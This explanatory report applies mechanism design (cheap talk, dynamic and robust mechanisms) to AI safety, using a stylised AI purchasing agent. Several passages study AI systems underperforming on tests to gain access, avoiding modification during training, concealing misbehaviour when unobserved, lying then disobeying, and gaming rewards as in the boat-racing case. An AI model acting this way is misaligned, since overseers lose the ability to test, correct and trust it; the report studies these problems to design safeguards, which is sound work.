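# Mechanism Design for AI Safety: Cheap Talk, Dynamic Mechanisms and Robust Mechanism Design

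## What mechanism design is and how it came to be applied to AI safety

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory concerned with choosing the rules of an interaction so that participants who pursue their own interests, and who know things the rule-maker does not, still bring about the outcome the rule-maker wants. Its usual subjects are auctions, voting procedures and contracts. Eric Maskin, who shared a Nobel prize for work in the field, called it the "engineering" side of economics in his prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007). Mechanism designers start from a desired outcome and work back to an institution that would produce it, whereas most economists study existing institutions and try to predict their results.

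AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A modern AI system acquires its aims and abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming, and developers discover them afterwards, incompletely, by testing. Developers therefore face a problem familiar to economists, that of setting terms for a party whose preferences and abilities they cannot observe and which may have reasons to hide them.

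### A cake and an auction

*Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) shows why mechanisms are needed with the example of a parent who wants to divide a cake between Alice and Bob so that each child thinks their own piece is at least half. The parent could cut the cake down the middle if the children saw it as the parent does, but they don't, and how each child sees the cake is private information that the parent lacks. So the parent lets Bob cut and Alice choose. Bob expects Alice to take whichever piece looks bigger to her, so he cuts two pieces that he would be equally happy to keep, and Alice takes the one she prefers. Each child then thinks their own piece is at least half, even though neither cares about fairness.

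In economists' terms, the parent is the designer and the children are agents. In work on AI safety, the agent is an AI system and the designer is the person or organisation that sets the rules, rewards and permissions the system faces. An agent's type is everything relevant that it knows about itself and the designer does not. For the children, that means their tastes in cake; for an AI system, it means its preferences, its abilities and its information about the world. The cut-and-choose rule is the mechanism. It creates a game, a situation in which what each child gets depends on the other's choice as well as their own. Economists predict the outcome of a game by looking for an equilibrium, most often a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own.

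A mechanism also depends on commitment, the designer's ability to bind itself to a rule that it may later wish to change. This is easy to overlook in the cake example because parents usually have it. Bob cuts evenly only because he believes that Alice will get to choose. If he suspects that the parent will step in after the cut and give him the bigger piece, he does better to cut unevenly. A company that can retrain an AI system or rewrite its permissions whenever it likes may have little ability to commit.

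Maskin adds that a mechanism must be incentive compatible, by which he means compatible with the participants' own objectives. In a narrower and more useful sense, a mechanism is incentive compatible when an agent's best choice is to report honestly and follow any instructions. The cake rule doesn't quite meet that standard. Suppose Bob cares only about size, Alice cares only about icing, all the icing is on one quarter of the cake, and Bob knows all this. He can cut off the iced quarter, let Alice take it, and keep the other three quarters. Each child still gets at least half by their own measure, so the parent still gets a fair division, but Bob's cut no longer shows how he values the cake. What agents know about one another can therefore change what a mechanism reveals, even when it still achieves its goal.

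An auction rule that William Vickrey proposed about sixty years ago meets the narrower standard. In Maskin's example, a government wants to give a radio licence to the company that values it most. If it asks the companies what the licence is worth to them, they all exaggerate. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, every company bids low to leave itself a profit. Under Vickrey's rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a company values the licence at $10 million and the top rival bid is $8 million, bidding $9 million would still win at a price of $8 million, while bidding $7 million would lose the licence and the $2 million gain. If the top rival bid were $11 million, bidding $12 million would win the licence for $1 million more than it is worth to the company. Each company's best strategy is therefore to bid its true value whatever the others do, and the government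 learns the values that it could not get by asking.

### What can serve as an incentive for an AI system

Vickrey's rule works on companies because they care about money, but an AI system has no obvious use for it. The word "incentive" also refers to several different things in this literature.

The most common incentive for an AI system is reward during training. A training procedure scores the system's behaviour and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Another incentive is permission to act, such as to run code, read an inbox or place a trade. Permissions work without payment because a system that prefers some actions to others has a stake in which ones it may take, and therefore in how it performs on the tests that decide this. A designer could also make promises about the system's future, such as keeping it in service or not retraining it, in return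 for good conduct now. Such a promise influences only a system that cares about its future and believes the designer, so it depends much more on the designer's ability to commit than a permission does.

Reward in training differs from a wage because training can change what an AI system is disposed to pursue. The cake rule does not alter how much Bob likes cake, but the designer of a training process partly creates the preferences that the process has to work with. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, from the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, points out that an adviser's preferences stay fixed in most of the economic literature, whereas developers can modify an AI system's preferences in response to what it did. A system that knows it is in training may then behave so as to avoid the modification.

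All this presupposes that an AI system has preferences in some sense. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), offers two readings. On the literal reading, training has left the system optimising for something, and the designer should treat not knowing exactly what as it would any other uncertainty. On the more metaphorical reading, "preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some quantity, without a theory of how it works internally. The second reading assumes less, but it holds only to the extent that the system's behaviour is coherent. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent, which is plausible but still a forecast.

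*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the children in the cake-cutting example with two AI agents that training has made greedy for cake. The user wants equal shares and, instead of changing the agents, imposes the rule that whoever cuts chooses second. This clearly illustrates the hope behind the whole approach, which is that rules can align a system without changing its objective. The difficulty is that the user in the example knows both agents want cake, while whoever deploys a real system can't be sure what it wants. Much of the work since then has gone into mechanisms that don't require this knowledge.

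This report is about incentives for AI systems themselves, not for the people developers pay to rate AI outputs or the companies that build AI, though economists study those incentives with much the same mathematics.

### Three tools

Cheap talk is communication through messages that are free to send, that the receiver cannot check and that bind nobody. Designers can use the theory of cheap talk, which goes back to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, to work out how much they can learn from an AI system's advice when its aims differ from theirs.

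Dynamic mechanisms run over several periods, so what an agent reports or does in one period can change the terms it faces in later ones. The question is whether a designer can get better behaviour from a continuing relationship than from a single encounter.

Robust mechanism design is the search for rules whose guarantees hold across a range of possible agents, beliefs or available actions, rather than for the rule that does best against one assumed agent. It suits a designer who knows very little about the system and wants to know what they can still count on.

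### From the planning debate to a reading group

Mechanism design grew out of a debate about socialism in the 1930s, when Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match the market and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not. According to Maskin's lecture, Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated by the debate's imprecision, set out to define its terms, and introduced the theory's central concepts, including incentive compatibility, in papers of 1960 and 1972. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a parallel theory that V. N. Burkov developed in Moscow from 1969 onwards, with planners and enterprises in place of sellers and bidders. It reports that the two schools did not cite each other at first. Novikov belongs to Burkov's school and has an interest in its claim to priority, but his survey is useful for dating the newer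 branches of the field. He places the rise of robust and dynamic design in the two decades after 2006, and the arrival of learning AI systems as both participants in mechanisms and designers of them in 2023.

Before August 2022, AI safety researchers had praised mechanism design but done little with it. That month Rubi Hudson, an economics PhD student then working on AI safety in Berkeley, advertised a reading group to change that. In the post, *Announcing: Mechanism Design for AI Safety* (2022), Hudson attributed the thin literature partly to a shortage of researchers with expertise in both fields and partly to a shortage of "shovel-ready problems". The post listed cheap talk, dynamic mechanisms and robust mechanism design among a dozen or so topics the group might cover, and left AI governance aside. Hudson planned for five to eight people to spend about eight hours a week on the group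 for twelve weeks.

The group's readings drew less on economics than the announcement suggests. The *Mechanism Design for AI Safety—Reading Group Curriculum* opens with Dylan Hadfield-Menell's long treatment of alignment as a principal-agent problem, paired with a shorter paper on incomplete contracts that Hudson later judged unnecessary. Much of the rest is AI research on how training can produce systems with goals of their own, how to get a system to accept being switched off, and how to reward predictions safely. One week covered dynamic mechanisms, with *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* as the reading, and the discussion turned to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Hudson had members skip the paper's two sections on experiments with human subjects as minimally relevant. The closest topic to cheap talk was a week on AI agents that learn to communicate, and sometimes to conceal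 what they are communicating. No paper on robust mechanism design appears in the twelve weeks, though one later reading, on eliciting honest answers from small groups, has "robust" in its title.

The group also planned to write a research agenda. In *Mechanism Design for AI Safety*, Hudson (2023) invited applications for a retreat for about ten people in Miami from 17 to 19 March 2023, to write a rough first draft that would be finished over the following weeks. No published agenda seems to have followed. The curriculum page, whose reading list was updated in October 2024, still describes the agenda as a plan, though that passage may be left over from 2022. After its first twelve weeks, the group moved to monthly meetings, and the reading list goes up to the twenty-fourth meeting.

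### Public money and ready problems

The agenda that did appear came from government. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund with more than £15 million for research on alignment and control. UK AISI said it had deliberately picked research areas that the AI safety community underrates. Economics was one of them, and UK AISI published its agenda for that area, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), on 1 August.

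The agenda seems almost to answer Hudson's complaint about a lack of ready problems. It sets out numbered questions under four headings, with reading suggestions for newcomers. Cheap talk comes under information design, where the main question is what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal and whether a designer can get it to reveal more. Robust mechanism design has its own heading, which covers whether safety measures hold up when a system can take actions nobody anticipated. The other two headings cover the limits of agents' reasoning, and collusion and commitment among AI systems. Dynamic mechanisms have no heading. The most closely related question is about training systems to care little or nothing about the future, so that they have less reason to seek power, and how much less useful this would make them.

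The money also addressed Hudson's other complaint, the lack of people. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and announced 60 grants early in 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records that the total available had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Mechanism design received only part of this, since the projects also cover mathematics, learning theory, cognitive science and other areas of economics. But one of the three projects that UK AISI describes in detail belongs to Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose 2005 paper the agenda cites for robust mechanism design. Few people with their background worked on AI safety when Hudson was looking for participants. It is unclear whether support will continue at this level. UK AISI had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but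 it has since written on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI described the Bergemann and Morris project as a study of how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and of "memory design", or how systems might be built to forget deliberately. The paper they published with Andrew Koh in September 2026, supported by the grant, concentrates on the more basic problem of setting rules for AI agents when the designer knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do. They thank Hudson in the acknowledgements, along with Cecilia Wood, who had reviewed a draft of the 2022 announcement, so the funded work is connected fairly directly to the reading group. Bergemann and colleagues call the paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised. A month later, *Dynamic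 Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) took up the tool that the government agenda had passed over. It extends a classic theorem, the revelation principle, to relationships over many periods. Under this principle, anything a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved by one in which agents report their types honestly.

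## Writing down the incentive problem and choosing a tool

Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent decide how much to spend on supplies each month. The right amount, θ, is between 0 and 1 (in millions of pounds), and the company considers every value in that range equally likely. The agent studies prices and stocks and learns θ exactly. If it spends a, the company loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent behaves as if its own loss were (a − θ − b)², where b, its bias, is how much more it prefers to spend than the company does.

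A mechanism is worth having if it gives the company a lower expected loss than either of two simple policies. The first is to do without the AI and always spend the same amount a, which gives an expected loss of (a − 1/2)² + 1/12. The best fixed amount is therefore 1/2, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The second is to let the agent choose the amount. The agent then always spends θ + b, and the company loses b². This is better than doing without the AI only when b is below about 0.29. The loss is 0.01 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.09 for a bias of 0.3.

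Bergemann and colleagues use this quadratic setting, without the purchasing story, for most of their worked examples. Their general framework covers many other cases, and a designer can use it as a checklist for turning an AI incentive problem into a model.

### The four parts of a type

The state is whatever the right action depends on, here θ. The agent's type has four parts:

- A, the actions it is able to carry out. A purchasing agent with no way into the payment system can suggest an order but can't place one.
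- u, its preferences, which attach a number to every combination of action and state. For the purchasing agent, u = −(a − θ − b)².
- h, its belief about the state before it looks into the matter.
- π, its information, meaning how likely it is to receive each possible signal in each state. A perfect signal reveals θ, and a poor one only narrows it down.

Alignment depends on u, and capability depends on A and π. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* also distinguishes capability from authorization. A covers what the agent can do, and the designer decides which of those actions to allow. The designer doesn't know the type but has a belief about how likely each type is. The agent may disagree with the designer about how likely each state is, provided it doesn't rule out any state the designer considers possible.

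### What it means for a trained model to have preferences

u is the hardest of the four parts to justify. Some philosophers would accept that AI systems literally have preferences. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of states, and finds good reason to think many AI systems have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents (systems built around a language model) have both. It acknowledges that some functionalists might disagree because these systems are internally so unlike humans.

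The metaphorical, as-if reading doesn't require any of this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is similarly pragmatic, noting that people often predict a language model well by asking what it believes and wants. But it warns that a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, notes that it is contested whether models have beliefs and goals at all, because users can prompt the same model into many roles.

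Bergemann and colleagues answer that their results can be read as conditional on the prompt. This works as long as the prompt stays the same between the report and the action, because their model assumes the agent has the same type when it makes both choices. If a company tests its purchasing agent under one prompt and deploys it under another, the agent's type may change between the test and the purchases. The objection is therefore more serious for mechanisms that test an agent before deploying it than for those where the report and the action happen in the same session.

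They also offer a normative reading, in which maximising a utility function is a standard for coherent agency. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. Market competition may eventually remove such inconsistencies, but a designer who assumes it already has will write rules that don't fit the system in use.

None of the readings requires the system to understand its situation. If developers retrain a system whenever they catch it misbehaving, the bad habits that survive are those that appear only when nobody is looking. An observer could describe the result as strategic concealment even if the system never formed a plan.

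### The order of events and the reports an agent can make

The agent goes on learning after it has reported, so the sequence matters:

1. The agent, which knows its type, makes a report.
2. The mechanism answers with a recommendation, which is a plan stating what to do after each signal the agent might receive.
3. The agent privately receives its signal.
4. The agent acts, and may do anything it is able to do.
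5. The agent gets its own payoff plus a reward, which depends on the report, the action and, if the designer can observe it, the state.

A report can be a statement, a test score, a proposed purchase that the agent submits for approval, or a record of behaviour on probation. A prohibition is a reward of minus infinity, so the same notation covers both training rewards and permissions. Unlike raising a wage, raising a reward in a training run need not cost the designer money. This removes the employer's trade-off between better incentives and a bigger wage bill, which is central to most economics of contracts.

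Tests limit which types an agent can claim to be. An agent that can negotiate in Japanese can pretend that it can't, but an agent that can't would fail a test of that ability. Bergemann and colleagues capture this with a verification order. They write t ⊵ t′ when type t can pass every test that t′ can pass, which means that t can claim to be t′. In the leading case, t ranks above t′ when it can do everything t′ can do and its signal is at least as informative for every purpose. Tests don't verify preferences in this way, so two purchasing agents with equal abilities and different biases can each claim to be the other.

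The order has to be transitive, so an agent that can pass as a second type must also be able to pass as any type the second can. They compare this to a certificate, which its holder can withhold but nobody can forge.

### Honesty, obedience and double deviations

A self-interested agent can lie to the designer about what it knows or ignore the designer's instructions. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses "adverse selection" for the problem of getting honest reports and "moral hazard" for the problem of getting obedience.

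Dealing with each separately is not enough. Suppose the company doesn't know whether its purchasing agent can sign long-term contracts. An agent with this ability values a long-term contract at 3 and an ordinary order at 1. The company wants only ordinary orders. If the agent admits to the ability, the company blocks long-term contracts and pays a bonus of 0.5. If the agent denies it, the company pays no bonus and blocks nothing, since there seems to be nothing to block.

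An able agent that is honest and obedient gets 1.5. If it admits the ability and tries to sign a long contract anyway, the block stops it. If it denies the ability and then places an ordinary order, it gets 1. The agent gains nothing by only lying or only disobeying, so a company that checked for each separately would think its rule was safe. But the agent can get 3 through a double deviation, in which it denies the ability and then signs a long contract.

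The company can fix the rule by blocking long contracts after either report, which has no downside if the agent really can't sign them. Likewise, in the general framework, after each report the designer can forbid every action that the plan for that report never uses, without hurting an honest agent. This works only if the block holds, which depends on engineering and security rather than incentives.

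### Why the designer can look only at honest mechanisms

There are too many ways to interview, test and reward an agent to compare them all. The revelation principle lets the designer consider only mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly and, in this setting, also obeys.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an agent that plays it as well as it can, lying or disobeying where that helps. In a new mechanism, the agent states its type. The designer works out what message that type would have sent in the old mechanism, feeds the message in, and works out what the type would have done next. The designer then recommends that action and attaches the old reward. An agent that reports honestly and follows the recommendation gets the same outcome as in the old mechanism.

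An agent gains nothing by lying in the new mechanism. Claiming to be t′ brings the same result as sending the message of t′ in the old mechanism. The agent chose not to send that message, though it could have, because anyone who can pass as t′ can send whatever t′ can send. In Myerson's version, a trustworthy mediator does any lying and disobeying on the agents' behalf, so an agent can't gain by cheating the mediator. The converse is immediate, since a mechanism built on honest reports is itself a mechanism.

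The step about sending whatever t′ can send relies on transitivity. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) shows when the principle still holds if agents are limited in what they can claim. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) presents Green and Laffont's abstract example of its failure, which is easy to restate in terms of AI systems. A strong system can pass as middling but not as weak, because such a large drop would look suspicious. A middling system can pass as middling or weak, and a weak one only as itself. All three want broad access. The designer wants to give broad access to the middling and weak systems and narrow access to the strong one.

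The designer can give the middling system broad access and withhold it from the strong one by granting it only to systems that score as weak. The middling system can underperform enough to get a weak score, but the strong one can't. No rule based on honest scores gives the same result, because it would have to grant broad access for a middling score, and the strong system would then underperform to get that score.

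Strausz repairs the revelation principle by separating what the agent says from the evidence it hands over. The middling system says truthfully that it is middling, and the mechanism then requires a weak test result, which the strong system can't produce. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a feasible time. This holds even when there are only two possible outcomes and all types have the same preferences. Bergemann and colleagues consider transitivity a reasonable assumption. For AI systems, it means that a system able to hide some of its ability convincingly can also hide more.

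Like the cake rule, the principle depends on commitment, because an agent won't report honestly if it expects the company to exploit its honesty. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is among the agent's best choices. Other equilibria with worse outcomes may exist, which matters more when several agents could collude.

### Two tests of whether a plan is possible

A designer who has settled on a plan still needs to know whether rewards can sustain it. For rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the state, Bergemann and colleagues give a complete answer in two conditions, one on obedience and one on honesty.

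For obedience, fix a type and write U(a, s) for its expected payoff from action a after signal s, before any reward. Write a(s) for the action the designer wants after s. For every loop of signals s₁, …, s_K that returns to s₁, the plan must satisfy

Σₖ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0. (O)

The agent could respond to each signal in a loop with the action meant for the next one. It would take the same actions in a different order, so its total reward would stay the same, and only its own preferences would determine whether it gains. Rewards can make the agent follow the plan if and only if no loop gives it an overall gain from this reordering.

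For example, a purchasing agent might have a bias of 0.4 and receive one of two signals, which reveal that the right spending level is 0.2 or 0.8. The company wants the agent to spend exactly the right level. After the low signal, the agent's favourite level is 0.6, so its loss is 0.16 if it spends 0.2 and 0.04 if it spends 0.8. It would therefore gain 0.12 by overspending. After the high signal, its favourite level is 1.2, so its loss is 0.16 if it spends 0.8 and 1 if it spends 0.2. It would therefore lose 0.84 by underspending. The sum in condition (O) is −0.12 + 0.84 = 0.72, so the plan satisfies the condition. Any penalty between 0.12 and 0.84 on spending 0.8 will make the agent spend the right level after both signals.

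The bias drops out of the sum, which in this case is always 2(0.8 − 0.2)(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.72. Rewards can therefore correct a constant taste for overspending, but not the taste of an agent whose favourite level falls as θ rises. If the favourite level is 1 − θ, for example, the sum is −0.72, and every penalty strong enough to stop the agent overspending after the low signal also makes it underspend after the high one.

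The company doesn't need to know the bias precisely here, because with only two signals a penalty of 0.3 works for any b from 0 to 0.55. When θ can be anything between 0 and 1, the company needs to charge the agent 2b for each unit of spending, which turns the agent's objective into −(a − θ)² plus terms the agent can't affect. If the company estimates the bias as b′, the agent behaves as if its bias were b − b′, and the company loses (b − b′)². The loss falls to zero when the company knows the bias and can base the reward on exact spending, so the purchasing problem is hard only when one of these conditions fails.

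The condition on honesty deals with the agent's private type. Let G(t, t′) be what type t can expect if it claims to be t′ and then does whatever suits it best under the rewards meant for t′. For every loop of types in which each can pass as the next, it must be possible to choose the rewards so that

Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0. (T)

Since G allows the liar to choose its action afresh, the condition takes care of double deviations.

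If more able agents can pass as less able ones but not the reverse, the verification order has no loops, and condition (T) holds automatically. The designer can then add a flat bonus to each report, large enough to make every ability worth admitting. Agents that differ only in their preferences can pass as one another, so loops do exist and the condition can fail. In this framework, honesty about abilities is therefore easier to induce than honesty about aims. But the bonus must be something the system values, and a company that can only grant or withhold permissions may not have such a bonus to offer.

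A computer can quickly check whether rewards can support a given plan when there are finitely many types, signals and actions. Finding the best plan is harder unless the problem has extra structure.

### What a reward can depend on

The company can reward only what it can observe. Bergemann and colleagues sort mechanisms by how precisely the designer measures the action and the state. Applied to the purchasing agent, their scheme looks like this:

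| | Never learns the right level | Learns it roughly | Learns it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of spending | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards for forecasts, judged against rough evidence | Rewards for forecasts, which draw out the agent's belief about the right level but not its preferences or abilities |
| Rough record of spending | Rewards for broad categories, such as staying under budget | Rewards for rough performance | Rewards for broad categories that change with the right level |
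| Exact record of spending | A charge for each level of spending, the same in every state | Charges adjusted to rough evidence | A charge for every combination, which gives the company its ideal outcome |

Most real tasks are a long way from the bottom right-hand corner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by treating a reward function as a contract. Ideally, the contract would be complete, with a reward for every action in every state, but people almost never manage to write one. They fail to foresee some circumstances, leave others out to save effort, and omit whatever a court couldn't verify. Designers of AI rewards face similar problems. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield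 consider such gaps routine and largely unavoidable, so they see the designer's task as choosing the best incomplete reward.

Sometimes it is better to reward measured performance less strongly than one could. The economists Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a school that pays teachers a fixed salary because pay linked to test scores would lead them to neglect what the tests don't measure. By the same logic, a company that can measure prices but not suppliers' reliability might do better to reward its purchasing agent only weakly for low prices.

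Their other main example suggests a need for more than mechanism design. A robot that earns a reward for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path if the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because law, custom and concern for reputation supply the missing terms. They conjecture that a robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such norms too.

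This exposes an assumption in the framework of Bergemann and colleagues. Their designer doesn't know which actions a particular agent can carry out, but it knows the full list of conceivable ones, and knocking over the vase isn't on it. The omission does no harm if the designer can forbid everything it hasn't approved, which is more or less possible when the agent only decides how much to spend. It is much less practical when the agent writes code or negotiates by email. UK AISI lists as an open question where to draw the line between what a designer can and can't write into the terms.

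### From the problem to a tool

The choice of tool depends first on whether the company can commit in advance to how it will respond to the agent. If it can't, it can only listen to the agent and then do what seems best, which is the situation cheap talk describes.

The choice of tool also depends on whether anyone can check what the agent reports. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can support, from monitoring, which produces evidence about its type or behaviour. A test of ability can serve as verification, and an audit of last month's spending is monitoring. If the company will later learn the truth, it can use a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the most in expectation when it states its true belief. If the company can test only abilities, it can use the results to determine the delegation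 set, the actions the agent may choose from.

The choice of tool also depends on whether the relationship continues and what the company is unsure of. A company that can assign probabilities to the agent's possible types can look for the mechanism that does best on average, but one that can't needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on those probabilities. These situations can overlap, since a company may have a continuing relationship with an agent whose abilities it can only partly test.

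| Question | Answer | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Can the designer commit to a rule? | No, it hears the report and then decides freely | Cheap talk |
| | Yes | One of the mechanisms below |
| Can anyone check the reports? | Yes, once the outcome is known | Proper scoring rule |
| | Yes, by tests that an agent can fail on purpose but can't pass by pretending | Delegation set that depends on test results |
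| | Only by comparison with other agents' reports | Several agents with opposed interests |
| | No | Delegation set that doesn't rely on reports |
| Is the relationship repeated? | Yes, and today's conduct can change tomorrow's terms | Dynamic mechanism |
| What is unknown? | The agent's type, but the designer can put odds on it | The mechanism that does best on average |
| | Which actions the agent can take | Robust contract |
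| | What the agent believes, or how its bias is distributed | Robust mechanism |

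## When an AI's advice is only words: the cheap talk model

Suppose the company takes back the spending decision. The purchasing agent still learns the right level θ, but now it only sends a message, and the company then spends whatever it thinks best. This is cheap talk, and the company doesn't commit in advance to any response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a message can convey in this setting. Its theorem covers a wide class of preferences, and the purchasing problem, with its quadratic losses and evenly spread θ, is the special case that economists use most.

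### Why honest reports collapse into intervals

Let the bias b be 0.1, and suppose the company believes whatever number the agent reports. When θ is 0.5, the agent wants the company to spend 0.6, so it reports 0.6. A company that knows the bias will subtract 0.1 from each report, so the agent adds 0.2, the company subtracts 0.2, and so on until the reports cluster at the top of the scale. Exact reporting can't last because the agent would always rather have the company believe a slightly higher number.

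Vague messages can survive, because the agent then has to choose between telling the truth and telling a big lie. Suppose the agent says only "low" or "high" and switches from one to the other when θ passes a boundary t. After "low" the company spends t/2, the middle of the lower interval, and after "high" it spends (1 + t)/2. An agent exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", so would an agent just below it, and the boundary would move. Its favourite level, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts:

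t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the company spends 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that knows θ is 0.29 would like the company to spend 0.39. That is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the agent truthfully says "low".

The same reasoning applies at every boundary when there are more messages. If the boundaries are t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1, indifference at t_j requires t_j + b = ¼ (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}), which rearranges to

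(t_{j+1} − t_j) − (t_j − t_{j−1}) = 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length ℓ, the N intervals together cover Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the agent can convey at most two different messages. If b is 0.25 or more, two intervals are impossible and the agent's advice conveys nothing, even though the two sides still agree that a higher θ calls for more spending.

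Within an interval of length ℓ the company's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. For b = 0.1 this is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for a company with no adviser.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
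| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

If the company lets the agent choose the amount, its loss is only b², or 0.01 at a bias of 0.1. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites a result by Wouter Dessein that, in this setting, handing over the decision is better than listening to advice whenever the advice conveys any information. Cheap talk therefore matters mostly for decisions that a designer won't hand over.

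The general theorem still holds, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and gave a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

### Babbling and the choice among equilibria

If the company ignores every message, the agent has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the company is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists at every bias, even when the two sides want the same thing. Whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with each smaller number of intervals, so an agent with a bias of 0.01 and its company could settle into any of seven equilibria. The words are also arbitrary, since "low" would work as well as "high" for the upper interval if both sides understood it that way.

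Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the agent learns θ both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. In the purchasing problem, the company's spending is right on average, so the agent's expected loss is always the company's plus b², and both rank the equilibria the same way. With a bias of 0.1, the agent's expected loss is 0.041 with two messages and 0.093 with babbling. Once the agent has learned θ, however, it may prefer babbling. If θ is 0.4, babbling leads the company to spend 0.5, which is what the agent wants, whereas two messages lead it to spend 0.65.

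Kartik describes a criterion for choosing among equilibria that he developed with Ying Chen and Joel Sobel. An equilibrium fails if an agent that knows θ has its lowest value would rather reveal this than follow the equilibrium. With babbling, an agent that knows θ is 0 wants the company to spend 0.1, but the company spends 0.5. The agent would rather prove that θ is 0 and have the company spend 0, so babbling fails. With two messages, the company spends 0.15, which the agent prefers to 0, so that equilibrium passes. But a real company and its AI system may not reach the two-message equilibrium, so a designer should treat the 0.031 as the best that cheap talk can deliver rather than as a guarantee.

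### An adviser whose bias is uncertain

The company probably won't know the bias exactly. Suppose it thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. In an equilibrium with two messages, an unbiased agent says "high" when θ is above about 0.41, and a biased one says it when θ is above about 0.21. The company can't tell which agent it has, so it spends about 0.17 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Its average loss is about 0.035, slightly more than the 0.031 it loses when it knows the bias is 0.1.

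An aligned agent would report θ exactly, but the company can't take its report at face value, because a biased agent would send the same report to get more spending. Kartik also discusses a 2007 model by Chen in which the sender simply tells the truth with some probability and the receiver believes the claim with some probability. Strategic senders then exaggerate, and there is only one equilibrium in which higher values lead to higher claims. Even small probabilities of honesty and belief can therefore determine which equilibrium occurs.

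### When lies have a price

Developers can penalise an AI system in training when they catch it lying. Its messages are then no longer cheap talk, and a fairly small penalty makes a large difference. In Kartik's model, an agent that claims to have seen x when the truth is θ loses k(x − θ)² from its payoff. He suggests several sources for this loss, including random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, and a dislike of lying. For AI systems, training might supply the audits and penalties, and perhaps the dislike of lying.

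Under his formulas, the purchasing agent with a bias of 0.1 and k = 1 claims about 0.6 when θ is 0.5, and the company, which expects this, spends 0.5. If the agent honestly claimed 0.5, the company would mark it down to about 0.4. The agent therefore exaggerates, even though doing so hurts it and deceives no one. It can't claim more than 1, so it claims 1 whenever θ is above 0.86, and the company then spends 0.93. Overall, the company loses only about 0.0002. With k = 0.25, the agent reveals θ up to about 0.62, and the company loses about 0.0045, which is a seventh of its loss under pure cheap talk and less than half its loss from letting the agent choose.

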